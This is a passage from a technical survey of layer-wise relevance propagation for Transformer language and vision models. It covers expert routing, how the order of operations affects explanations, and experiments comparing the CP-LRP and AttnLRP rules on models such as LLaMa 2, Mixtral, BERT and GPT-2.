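A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with several, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a small linear layer, the router, computes one logit per expert. The model applies a softmax to the k largest logits and uses the resulting weights to sum the outputs of the corresponding experts.

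As in attention, CP-LRP can hold the router's weights constant and give all the relevance to the experts' outputs, while AttnLRP gives half to the weights and passes that half through the softmax rule to the logits.

The example below has three experts and k = 2. Each expert's output is its contribution to the explained score. The weighted sum of the outputs, 2.46, is the relevance to divide.

| Expert | Logit | Weight | Output | Output's relevance, CP-LRP | Output's relevance, AttnLRP | Logit's relevance, AttnLRP |
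|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 3 | 2.19 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.9 | None | −4 if used | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AttnLRP shows that more weight on the first expert and less on the second would raise the score. However, neither method shows how close the third expert came to being used. If its logit rose from 0.9 to 1.1, it would replace the second expert, and the sum would fall from 2.46 to 0.98. Top-k selection is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A router can therefore receive relevance for how it mixes the chosen experts, but not for choosing them.

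With k = 1, there is no mixing of experts, and the softmax over a single logit always outputs 1. The softmax rule therefore assigns no relevance to the logit, and half of the relevance is lost. If a model instead applies the softmax to all the logits before choosing an expert, the logits of unused experts affect the weights and can receive relevance.

### The ablation on LLaMa 2 and Mixtral

To test how much each kind of layer contributes to AttnLRP's results, Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP in the whole network and then switched to AttnLRP's rules for one kind of layer after another. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gates or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by holding the nonlinear factor constant.

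The table gives the area between the two perturbation curves for LLaMa 2-7b. For Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model, it gives the share of questions where the most relevant token was in the annotated answer, followed by the overlap between positive relevance and that answer.

| Layers with AttnLRP's rules | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token | Mixtral, overlap |
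|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Attention, gates and routing | – | – | 0.96 | 0.72 |

On LLaMa 2, about half of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP comes from how it handles the gates (53% on film reviews and 47% on Wikipedia). Comparing the two complete methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of their attention rules, despite the methods' names. The ablation also omits the combination that Arora and colleagues later used, which treats attention weights as constant and divides relevance equally at the gates. Because the ablation adds the rules in only one order, it doesn't measure how much the gate rule would have helped on its own.

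The gate results are still the clearest evidence here for equal division. Apart from the effect of small stabilisers, both rules pass the product's full relevance down to the token's vector. They differ only in how they divide it among the features.

On Mixtral, the routing rule raised the top-token score by 0.18, nearly as much as the attention rule did. But like the attention rule, it changes two things at once, giving relevance to the router and halving what the experts' outputs receive. The halving alone could have improved the explanations. The Mixtral test also covers only one model and one dataset. It relies on the assumption that the relevant evidence lies in the annotated answer, which Achtibat and colleagues consider not entirely accurate, but good enough to identify a trend.

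### Newer expert models

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examined how to decompose expert layers in two Granite models. Each expert layer adds its output to the skip connection, as an ordinary feed-forward layer does, so the method for dividing a score between whole blocks doesn't change. But each expert has its own gate and signal, so when two inputs go to different experts, their gates cannot be compared neuron by neuron. LRP can still explain each input separately, but averaging gate relevance over many inputs only makes sense within one expert.

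*RouterInterp* (2026) directly studies why a router picks an expert. It describes experts in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B by the interpretable features that are active when an expert is in use, and scores the descriptions with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The average F1 was 0.492 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.602 for OLMoE, compared with 0.299 and 0.342 for a baseline that looks up single tokens. These descriptions address the choice of experts, which the derivative of the router's weights misses, but they cover an expert's behaviour across many inputs and do not divide up the score of one prediction, as relevance propagation does.

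## Decomposing single operations or whole blocks

Every propagation rule applies to a unit of the network, such as a linear layer, a product or a softmax. These units usually match the steps that software uses to compute the network. But software can often compute the same function in different steps, and the explanation can change as a result. Larger units make such changes less likely, but they show less of what happens inside.

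### The order of multiplication

You et al. illustrate the problem using the function f = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which give an output of 24. The uniform rule gives half of the relevance to the factor that the network multiplies last. This is x₃ if the network computes x₁x₂ first, and x₁ if it computes x₂x₃ first. The function, output and gradients are the same in both cases.

| Method | To x₁ | To x₂ | To x₃ |
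|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule, x₁x₂ first | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Uniform rule, x₂x₃ first | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Uniform rule, one product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| x₁ and x₂ held constant | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out score | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The order matters only because the rule handles the product in two steps. When the rule is applied once to all three factors, it gives each 8 units, the same as Integrated Gradients. Holding x₁ and x₂ constant, as CP-LRP does with attention weights, also gives the same result in either order. Implementation invariance therefore rules out the first two rows but is no basis for choosing between the others.

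### Two equivalent networks for handwritten digits

To test this on real data, You et al. used linear attention, which omits the softmax. Its output is QKᵀV, where the rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values. Computing QKᵀ first gives the usual matrix of attention weights, which is large for long inputs. Computing KᵀV first gives the same output without that matrix. With the experiment's 196 tokens and 32 features, the intermediate result then has 1,024 entries instead of 38,416.

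They trained the networks on handwritten digits reduced to 14×14 pixels, with one token per pixel. The two networks had the same weights and 85% accuracy, and differed only in the order of the two products. The table shows the average correlations between explanations.

| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 in both |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 in both |
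| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 in one, −0.07 in the other |

(The paper labels the two orders inconsistently, so it is unclear which network has the positive correlation.)

The disagreement between AttnLRP's two explanations has a simple form. Let q_i, k_i and v_i be the relevance that Gradient×Input gives pixel i through the queries, keys and values. AttnLRP halves relevance at each product, so apart from the effect of stabilisers, the pixel's relevance is

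QKᵀ first: ¼q_i + ¼k_i + ½v_i

KᵀV first: ½q_i + ¼k_i + ¼v_i

The difference is ¼(v_i − q_i). Every pixel contributes to the queries, keys and values, so the two explanations can still be similar, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.79.

Treating QKᵀV as one product of three factors would give ⅓(q_i + k_i + v_i) in both networks. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same result if the network has no biases or positional encodings, because the score is then a sum of products of three pixel values. Decomposing the whole product at once would therefore remove the disagreement, but it could also carry over the correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores.

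Those correlations with leave-one-out scores should be treated with some caution. You et al. divided each explanation by its sum before correlating, which reverses every sign when the sum is negative. An accuracy of 85% is also low for handwritten digits, since the fully connected networks trained by Guillemot et al. reached more than 97%.

### What carries over to softmax attention

In an ordinary Transformer, the softmax comes between the two products, so software cannot compute KᵀV first. You et al. acknowledge that this prevents a direct test. Their experiment does not show that AttnLRP explains two equivalent softmax networks differently. The key bias discussed earlier is better evidence of such a difference, because it changes the keys' relevance but not the function.

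The experiment casts doubt on the sizes of AttnLRP's shares. In linear attention, computing KᵀV first would give the larger share to the queries instead of the values. Softmax attention fixes the order of multiplication, but that order is still a weak reason for giving the values more relevance.

### One rule per tensor operation

The smallest practical unit is a single operation on arrays of numbers, such as an addition or a matrix product. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) build DynamicLRP from such operations to make maintenance easier, not to achieve implementation invariance. Zennit and LXT attach rules to modules, the larger components from which programmers assemble networks, so a new kind of module can require a new rule or a modified copy of the model. But new architectures mostly rearrange the same basic operations.

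PyTorch records these operations in a computation graph so that it can compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward and applies a propagation rule at each operation. But the graph stores only the values needed for gradients. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so PyTorch stores neither value, although LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them.

DynamicLRP handles this with a placeholder called a promise. Suppose a skip connection supplies 2, a linear layer computes 3 · 2 = 6, and their sum, 8, has 8 units of relevance. At the addition, the software sets the relevance aside and searches each branch for the nearest operation with enough stored data to recover the missing summand. The linear layer's multiplication has stored 3 and 2, so the software can recompute the 6. If other operations lie in between, it runs them forward again on the recovered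 value. Once it has both summands, it divides the relevance and sends each share down the path it recorded during the search.

Skip connections can block this search, because one branch may need a value that the software can reach only after advancing along the other branch. DynamicLRP then lets the search run ahead of the usual order. It still processes each operation only once, so running time grows with network size, as in an ordinary backward pass. In the vision Transformer ViT-B/16, 224 of the 779 operations needed a promise.

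With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 models, including convolutional networks, language models, speech models and Mamba. This coverage doesn't show whether the rules are good ones for each model.

The table compares DynamicLRP with module-based software. The score is again the area between the two perturbation curves (higher is better). (The paper's text and tables disagree about which image dataset belongs to which network.)

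| Network | Method | Score | Images per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG-16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |

The tie on ViT-B/16 is weak evidence about the effect of decomposing single operations, because Lee and Millan Arias modelled their settings on AttnLRP's and skipped the softmax, much as CP-LRP does. They also used DynamicLRP to explain answers to reading-comprehension questions, and the most relevant token lay in the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. They ran no other method on these two models, so the figures show that DynamicLRP works there but not that it works better than other methods.

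Decomposing a model into smaller units also creates more places where the order of computation can matter. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. The table applies this rule to 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, with a total relevance of 2.

| Division | To 3 | To −2 | To 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, any order | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| By absolute values, 3 and −2 added first | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
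| By absolute values, −2 and 1 added first | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The explanation of a softmax may also depend on how it is implemented. DynamicLRP has one rule for a softmax written as a single operation, and separate rules for the exponentials, sums and divisions from which a programmer could build one.

*HiLRP* also tries to cover new architectures without deriving new rules, but it sorts operations into just four types: linear maps, products of two computed signals, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements such as cutting an image into windows. Some vision Transformers merge neighbouring patches partway through the network, and *HiLRP* treats each merge as one linear map on the joined vectors. In five such models, AttnLRP without rules for these steps produced relevance that fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew severalfold, yet the heatmaps still located the objects well.

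Checking conservation is therefore a good way to find missing rules, but it cannot detect a dependence on order, since 6 + 6 + 12 and 12 + 6 + 6 both equal 24. This matters for *HiLRP* because one of its models, EfficientViT, uses linear attention.

### Backward attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* merges some of the steps inside attention. It uses a game with two players, one supporting the output and one opposing it, who follow a route back to the inputs. At each active neuron, the route continues through a positive or a negative weight, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. An input's relevance is the weighted frequency of routes that reach it on the supporting player's turn, minus the weighted frequency of routes that reach it on the opposing player's turn.

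For the earlier neuron with contributions 2, 1 and −2, suppose α = 2 and β = 1. Among the positive contributions, the route goes to x₁ with probability 2/3 and to x₂ with probability 1/3. Multiplying by α gives relevances of 1.33 and 0.67. The negative route always goes to x₃, where the change of turn flips the sign and multiplying by β gives −1. These relevances match the αβ-rule's, and the paper proves that the game reproduces the rule exactly in ReLU networks. Another version of the game reproduces the gradient.

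The game holds the attention weights constant and treats the weighted sum and the value matrix as a single linear map from the token vectors to the head's output, instead of applying the αβ-rule to each in turn.

The numerical head from the earlier sections shows the difference. Its attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, its values are 2 and −2, and its output and relevance are both 1. Suppose the value matrix computes each token's value as its feature a minus its feature b, with a = 3 and b = 1 for token 1, and a = 1 and b = 3 for token 2.

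| Rule | Unit | Token 1, a | Token 1, b | Token 2, a | Token 2, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Separate or merged | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Separate | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Merged | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Feature a of token 2 raises the output, but the αβ-rule gives it −2 units when applied to each step separately. This happens because the rule assumes a positive sum, and token 2's value is negative. Merging the steps removes this intermediate value and corrects both signs for token 2. LRP-0 gives the same result either way, as it did when batch normalisation was merged into a neighbouring layer.

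The paper's experiments do not include the separate version, so they do not measure how much merging helps. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 on images with outlined objects. Lower is better for pixel flipping, a perturbation test, and for sensitivity, which measures how much the explanation changes when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Agreement with outlines | Pixel flipping | Maximum sensitivity |
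|---|---|---|---|
| Game, exact αβ-rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

The tuned version located objects better than any other method tested and kept this lead on Pascal VOC without new tuning (0.459, against 0.413 for the best method from outside the game). Merging cannot explain the lead, since the exact αβ-rule with the same merged unit scored only 0.509. The tuned version raises contributions to the power 2.5 before dividing relevance, which turns a ratio of 2:1 into about 5.7:1. It also reduces the attention weights of tokens whose keys are sensitive to noise, so it no longer uses the model's actual attention. Both changes concentrate relevance on fewer patches. AttnLRP did better than the tuned version at pixel flipping.

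The game can also be used to compare routes instead of heatmaps. When the experimenters randomised ViT-B/16 layer by layer, the distribution of routes changed about as much as it would for a fully random model, but the exact αβ-rule's heatmaps kept more of their original structure than those of any other method. The heatmaps therefore fail the randomisation test even though the calculation behind them changes.

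Even with the attention steps merged, the method as a whole still depends on the implementation. At an addition, the routing game gives half of the relevance to each summand, whatever their sizes. In a sum of three terms, the term added last therefore gets half and the other two get a quarter each, which is the same problem as with a product of three factors.

### Whole modules as units

Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (*LIG*; Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses much larger units. It treats each attention head as one unit and everything after the heads in the same layer, including the skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward network, as another.

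Integrated Gradients requires a single output number, but a head outputs a vector for each token. The method therefore moves all the input vectors in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and measures how far the output vector u_j for token j moves from its starting point:

A_j(a) = ‖u_j(a) − u_j(0)‖₂

where a runs from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients divides the final distance among the input tokens. Dividing each token's part by the total gives shares that add up to 1, which takes the place of conservation. To get a token's share for the layer, the method multiplies its share in each head by that head's share in the rest of the layer, and adds up the products.

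These shares can change when the boundaries between units move, but not when the order of operations inside a unit changes, because Integrated Gradients depends only on the function that the unit computes. To measure the effect of moving the boundaries, Suzuki and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to the whole layer at once and compared the two sets of shares for BERT-base on 1,700 sentences. The table gives the smallest distance they found between the sets for each baseline, where 0 means they are identical.

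| Baseline for the whole layer | Smallest distance |
|---|---|
| Every token replaced by a copy of token j | 0.214 |
| All vectors zero | 0.769 |
| Copies of token j, with an estimate of its own share added | 0.784 |

They warn against comparing these values directly, because the baseline also affects their scale. The skip connection probably explains much of the gap. The combined shares include only routes through attention heads, whereas the whole-layer version also includes the route from token j's vector through the skip connection. If the baseline consists of copies of token j, token j's vector does not change along the path, so the skip connection contributes nothing and the two versions agree better.

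These shares measure how far a token moves the next layer's vector, not whether the movement supports a particular class, so they are not relevances in the LRP sense. Suzuki and colleagues did not run a perturbation test or compare the shares with leave-one-out scores.

The method also requires a lot of computation. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a 20-token sentence needs 2,880 integrals for the heads alone. At 32 steps per integral, this makes about 92,000 gradient computations, though each covers only one head. LRP needs a single backward pass through the network. Suzuki and colleagues say they tested only BERT-base because of the computation required.

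### Canonising an attention block

You et al. suggest canonising whole attention blocks, by analogy with merging batch normalisation into a convolution. They leave the method to future work, and nobody appears to have published one for a complete block, including the softmax. *Playing the Network Backward* comes closest, but it merges only the linear part.

Batch normalisation is easier to handle because merging it with a neighbouring linear layer produces another linear layer, which already has propagation rules. A complete attention head is not linear, so treating it as one unit would require a new rule. Integrated Gradients could supply one, but it would again require extra computation and a choice of baseline.

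Only the fixed matrices merge exactly. Leaving biases aside, the attention logits depend on the query and key matrices only through their product (with rotary encodings, this product also depends on the distance between the tokens). The value matrix and the output matrix that follows the heads also act only through their product. Merging each pair would make the explanation independent of how the network factors these products. This would change almost nothing under AttnLRP with a small ε, where the intermediate values cancel as they do under LRP-0, but it could make a larger difference under the γ- and αβ-rules.

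Whether a larger unit is worthwhile depends on what the explanation is for. In the copying head that continues "red 7 blue 4 red" with 7, a rule for the whole head could give relevance to both "red" and "7", but it would not show that "red" acted through the query and keys and "7" through its value. That is enough for finding the important words. Finding the neurons or attention weights behind a prediction requires smaller units, but their relevance depends partly on how the network is written.

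Linear attention is an exception, because decomposing a larger unit there has almost no drawbacks. Giving a third of the relevance to each of Q, K and V still takes only one backward pass, removes the dependence on order and keeps their relevances separate.

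## Experiments that compare the attention rules

Three studies have compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on Transformers with an ordinary softmax. AttnLRP did better on LLaMa 2, Mixtral and Llama 3.2, and CP-LRP did better on GPT-2. The two studies that used BERT gave conflicting results.

### Removing tokens from LLaMa 2

Achtibat and colleagues tested their own method, AttnLRP, with perturbation tests on LLaMa 2-7b. They removed tokens by replacing their vectors with zeros, and scored each method by the area between the two perturbation curves, where a larger area is better. For film reviews, they added a linear classifier to the frozen model and trained it to 93% accuracy. For Wikipedia articles, the model predicted the next word after up to 512 tokens. Each test used 4,000 texts.

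| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The gap between the two LRP methods is many times the standard error, which is at most 0.05 on film reviews and 0.13 on Wikipedia. Tuning can't explain the gap either, because both methods use the ε-rule in all linear layers here and have no other setting to adjust. But in the earlier ablation, about half of the gap came from the gates. With AttnLRP's rule in attention alone, the Wikipedia score was 9.49, which is below that of rollout with gradients, which uses no propagation rules.

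### Finding the answer in a text

For a test that removes no input, Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset that marks the answer's position in the text. They explained only correct answers and used the same two measures as in the Mixtral ablation, one based on the most relevant token and the other on the overlap with the marked answer.

| Method | Mixtral 8x7b, top token | Mixtral 8x7b, overlap | Flan-T5-XL, top token | Flan-T5-XL, overlap |
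|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

On Flan-T5 the two LRP methods score almost the same. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the much larger gap on Mixtral to its gates and expert routing, which fits their ablation. AtMan, which suppresses the attention to one token at a time and records the effect, has a higher overlap than AttnLRP on Mixtral.

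The columns for the two models also come from slightly different tests. Flan-T5 usually gives only the answer, so Achtibat and colleagues explained its first output token. Mixtral writes whole sentences, so they added up the heatmaps of all the tokens that make up the answer.

In one of their examples, Mixtral answers "France" when asked which country Normandy is in. AttnLRP gave the most relevance to "France" in the text, and CP-LRP gave the most to "Normandy". CP-LRP's explanation counts as a failure in this test, although the model could hardly have answered without finding "Normandy" first. The copying head would suggest the opposite result, because there CP-LRP credits only the copied word. A rule's behaviour in one head is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in a network with 32 layers of attention, gates and experts.

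### γ in vision Transformers

In image models, the attention rule matters far less than the rule for the linear layers. The scores below come from the same perturbation test, run on 3,200 ImageNet images by setting pixels to zero. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for 100 regions of each image from 2,000 altered copies.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
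| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Replacing the ε rule with the γ rule raises CP-LRP's score by 3.53 on ViT-B-16 and by about 2 on the larger models. Switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP then adds 0.13, 0.20 and 0.07 on the same models. The last gain is barely larger than the sampling error.

Achtibat and colleagues use the generalised γ-rule, with γ set to 0.25 in the convolution that turns patches into vectors and 0.05 in the linear layers outside attention. They keep the ε-rule for the layers that produce queries, keys and values and for the layer that follows the heads. In the earlier example neuron with contributions 2, 1 and −2, a γ of 0.05 would shrink the negative relevance only from −2 to −1.74. But it acts in every block, so the reductions multiply.

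They found these settings by scoring candidates with perturbation tests, and they warn that other models may need different values. Because the table uses the same kind of test, the tuning favours the γ versions over CP-LRP with ε, which had nothing to tune, though several of the competing methods were also tuned. The search gave the same settings for CP-LRP and AttnLRP, so the comparison between those two is fair.

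The table doesn't include AttnLRP with the ε-rule, so we can't tell whether the attention rule would matter more, or do harm, when the linear layers are noisy. Language models apparently don't need the γ-rule, since Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise in the heatmaps for these models. They suspect this is partly because text is discrete.

### Subject–verb agreement

Arras and colleagues avoided removal by using their grammar benchmark, in which the verb's subject should get the relevance. They explained the difference between the scores of the singular and plural verb forms and checked whether the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. Their benchmark has about 29,000 natural sentences, and they evaluated only those where the model chose the right verb form. They use "LRP" to mean CP-LRP. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient at each token.

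| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

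AttnLRP is clearly the best method on both Llama models. On both GPT-2 models it comes third, behind two methods that hold the attention weights constant. Two of the researchers who ran the comparison also worked on AttnLRP, which makes its weaker result on GPT-2 more credible.

A measure based on the subject's exact rank gives nearly the same results, except that the plain gradient comes first on BERT-base (0.718 against 0.705 for AttnLRP). When the measure is the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject, CP-LRP moves ahead of ALTI-Logit on GPT-2.

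The task should suit CP-LRP because the subject supplies the content that the verb has to match. AttnLRP can also give relevance to other words that may help a head attend to the subject, but the test counts only the subject. This makes AttnLRP's lead on Llama more impressive.

Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the model families differ. Neither gates nor the order of normalisation separates GPT-2 from the other two families, since only Llama has gates and only BERT normalises after each block instead of before it. Gates may contribute to the gap on Llama, because CP-LRP and AttnLRP also divide relevance differently in gated products, but they can't explain why AttnLRP also beats CP-LRP on BERT.

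Special tokens might explain why the results differ between models. BERT and Llama normally put a marker at the start of every input, but GPT-2's standard tokeniser doesn't. In Arras and colleagues' Llama heatmaps, ALTI-Logit gave this marker a lot of relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues noticed the same with CP-LRP on LLaMa 2. If the marker often ranks in the top two, methods with constant attention weights would lose accuracy on BERT and Llama but not on GPT-2. This is only a guess, but leaving the marker out of the ranking would be an easy way to test it.

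### Leave-one-out scores for BERT

You and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, tested which variant comes closer to leave-one-out scores on two BERT-base models trained to classify sentiment, one on single sentences (SST) and one on whole film reviews (IMDB). They removed a token by masking it so that no other token could attend to it. The table gives the average correlation with the leave-one-out scores and the gap between the two perturbation curves, and higher is better for both.

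| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with the leave-one-out scores. AttnLRP is better at picking out the most important tokens, but CP-LRP better identifies the unimportant ones. When the most relevant tokens are removed first, the curve averages 0.05 for AttnLRP and 0.22 for CP-LRP. When the least relevant are removed first, the averages are 0.88 and 1.00. The gap between the two averages is slightly larger for AttnLRP.

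In their introduction, You and colleagues say that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on such perturbation measures, but their own results support this only on SST. On IMDB, CP-LRP has the larger gap, and the two methods are nearly equal on correlation. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better on IMDB reviews, but they tested LLaMa 2, where the gates also affect the result.

In the first row of the table, leave-one-out scores agree perfectly with themselves by definition, but their perturbation gap on IMDB is less than half that of either LRP variant. The verdict appears many times in a long review, so removing one word changes little, and single-word scores are a poor guide to the order in which to remove many words. You and colleagues also removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 for the perturbation curves but one at a time for the leave-one-out scores. A method that approximated leave-one-out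 scores perfectly would therefore do worse than both LRP variants on this perturbation test.

The correlations also share a weakness with the digit experiment, because dividing each explanation by its sum can reverse its signs. This may have hurt AttnLRP more than CP-LRP, since AttnLRP's softmax rule allows the sum to differ from the output score.

### Changing the rule layer by layer

You and colleagues also started from AttnLRP and switched to CP-LRP's attention rule in only some of BERT's 12 layers.

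| Layers with CP-LRP's rule | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, changing only the upper six layers produces the whole improvement in correlation. Changing only the tenth layer raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers.

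The IMDB results support this only in part. The best correlations come from changing the first seven to nine layers and leaving the last ones unchanged. Changing only the last two lowers the correlation to 0.20 but widens the perturbation gap, so which rule looks better in those layers depends on the measure.

The SST gaps also vary widely from row to row. Going back to AttnLRP's rule in the first layer alone raises the gap from 0.79 to 0.98, an increase nearly five times the 0.04 difference between the two complete methods. You and colleagues report no standard errors, so AttnLRP's advantage on this measure may well be chance.

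### Zeroing a token and masking it

Achtibat and colleagues set a removed token's vector to zero, whereas You and colleagues masked the token. A token with a zero vector still has a key, usually close to zero, so it keeps a positive attention weight. A masked token has no weight, and the softmax redistributes its attention among the other tokens.

If a head has no biases, two logits of zero, and values of 3 and 1, its output and relevance are both 2.

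| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when zeroed | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output when masked | 1 | −1 |
| CP-LRP | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| AttnLRP | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Zeroing the second token lowers the output, but masking it raises the output, because the head then attends only to the larger value. CP-LRP matches the zeroing scores exactly. AttnLRP gives the same proportions here, but only because the logits are zero. If both logits were 1, the two tokens would receive 0.875 and 0.125 through their values and keys, which is closer to the masking scores. If both were −1, they would receive 0.625 and 0.375, which is further from them.

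So neither rule approximates masking reliably, even in a single head. The example also gives no reason to expect the SST result, where CP-LRP agreed better with masked tokens. But it does show that the effect of removing a token depends on how the token is removed, so two comparisons that use different kinds of removal can disagree without either being wrong.

### Patching heads and neurons

Inside the network, an experimenter can overwrite one component and observe the effect. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, copies a component's activation from one run into the other and records the change in the output. This takes a separate forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from a single gradient:

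change ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

where a is the component's activation and a′ its replacement. *RelP*, short for relevance patching, puts LRP's modified gradient in place of the ordinary one and reports closer agreement with activation patching.

GELU shows why this can help. If a patch raises a neuron's input from −1.5 to 2, its output rises by 2.05. GELU slopes slightly downward at −1.5, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.45. The fraction g(z)/z that LRP uses predicts a rise of 0.23, which is much too small but has the right sign.

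*RelP* keeps the ordinary gradient inside attention, so its success supports LRP's rules for the other layers but does not help choose between CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question. The method sends the vector that represents the predicted word backward through the frozen network. In attention, the route through the values has weight 0.5 and the routes through the queries and keys have 0.25 each. At a gated product, both factors have weight 0.5. AttnLRP uses the same shares, and the softmax step comes from Achtibat and colleagues, so with these settings the method is nearly the same as AttnLRP.

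The backward method was compared with activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 sentences in which the model has to work out who receives something. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. They also agreed in sign for every head with a real effect. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but around 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order means little. On SQuAD v2, the backward method took 129 seconds and activation patching took nearly an hour and a half.

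The same paper bears on the conservation dispute because it measures the normalised gap between the inputs' total relevance and the output score. The gap is 0.73 for the method and 1.01 for Gradient×Input, where 0 would be perfect conservation. The softmax's hidden bias seems to absorb most of the relevance between the output and the inputs, even though each layer loses only about 2.3%.

Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP in *CRANE* to find feed-forward neurons in LLaMA2-7B that matter more for one language than for others. Switching off the neurons chosen for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, while switching off an equal number of random neurons lowered it to 36%. Switching off the chosen neurons also lowered accuracy on an English test from 46% to 35%, so they were not exclusive to Vietnamese. The method failed for Chinese, where switching off the chosen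 neurons lowered accuracy less than switching off random ones. Le and Li did not test CP-LRP.

### Varying the shares on newer models

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues' method beat all its main competitors at finding important tokens in three tasks, and they report the same ranking on models such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-32B. These results show that AttnLRP's shares work well on newer models, but not that they work better than CP-LRP's, because none of the main competitors was an LRP variant.

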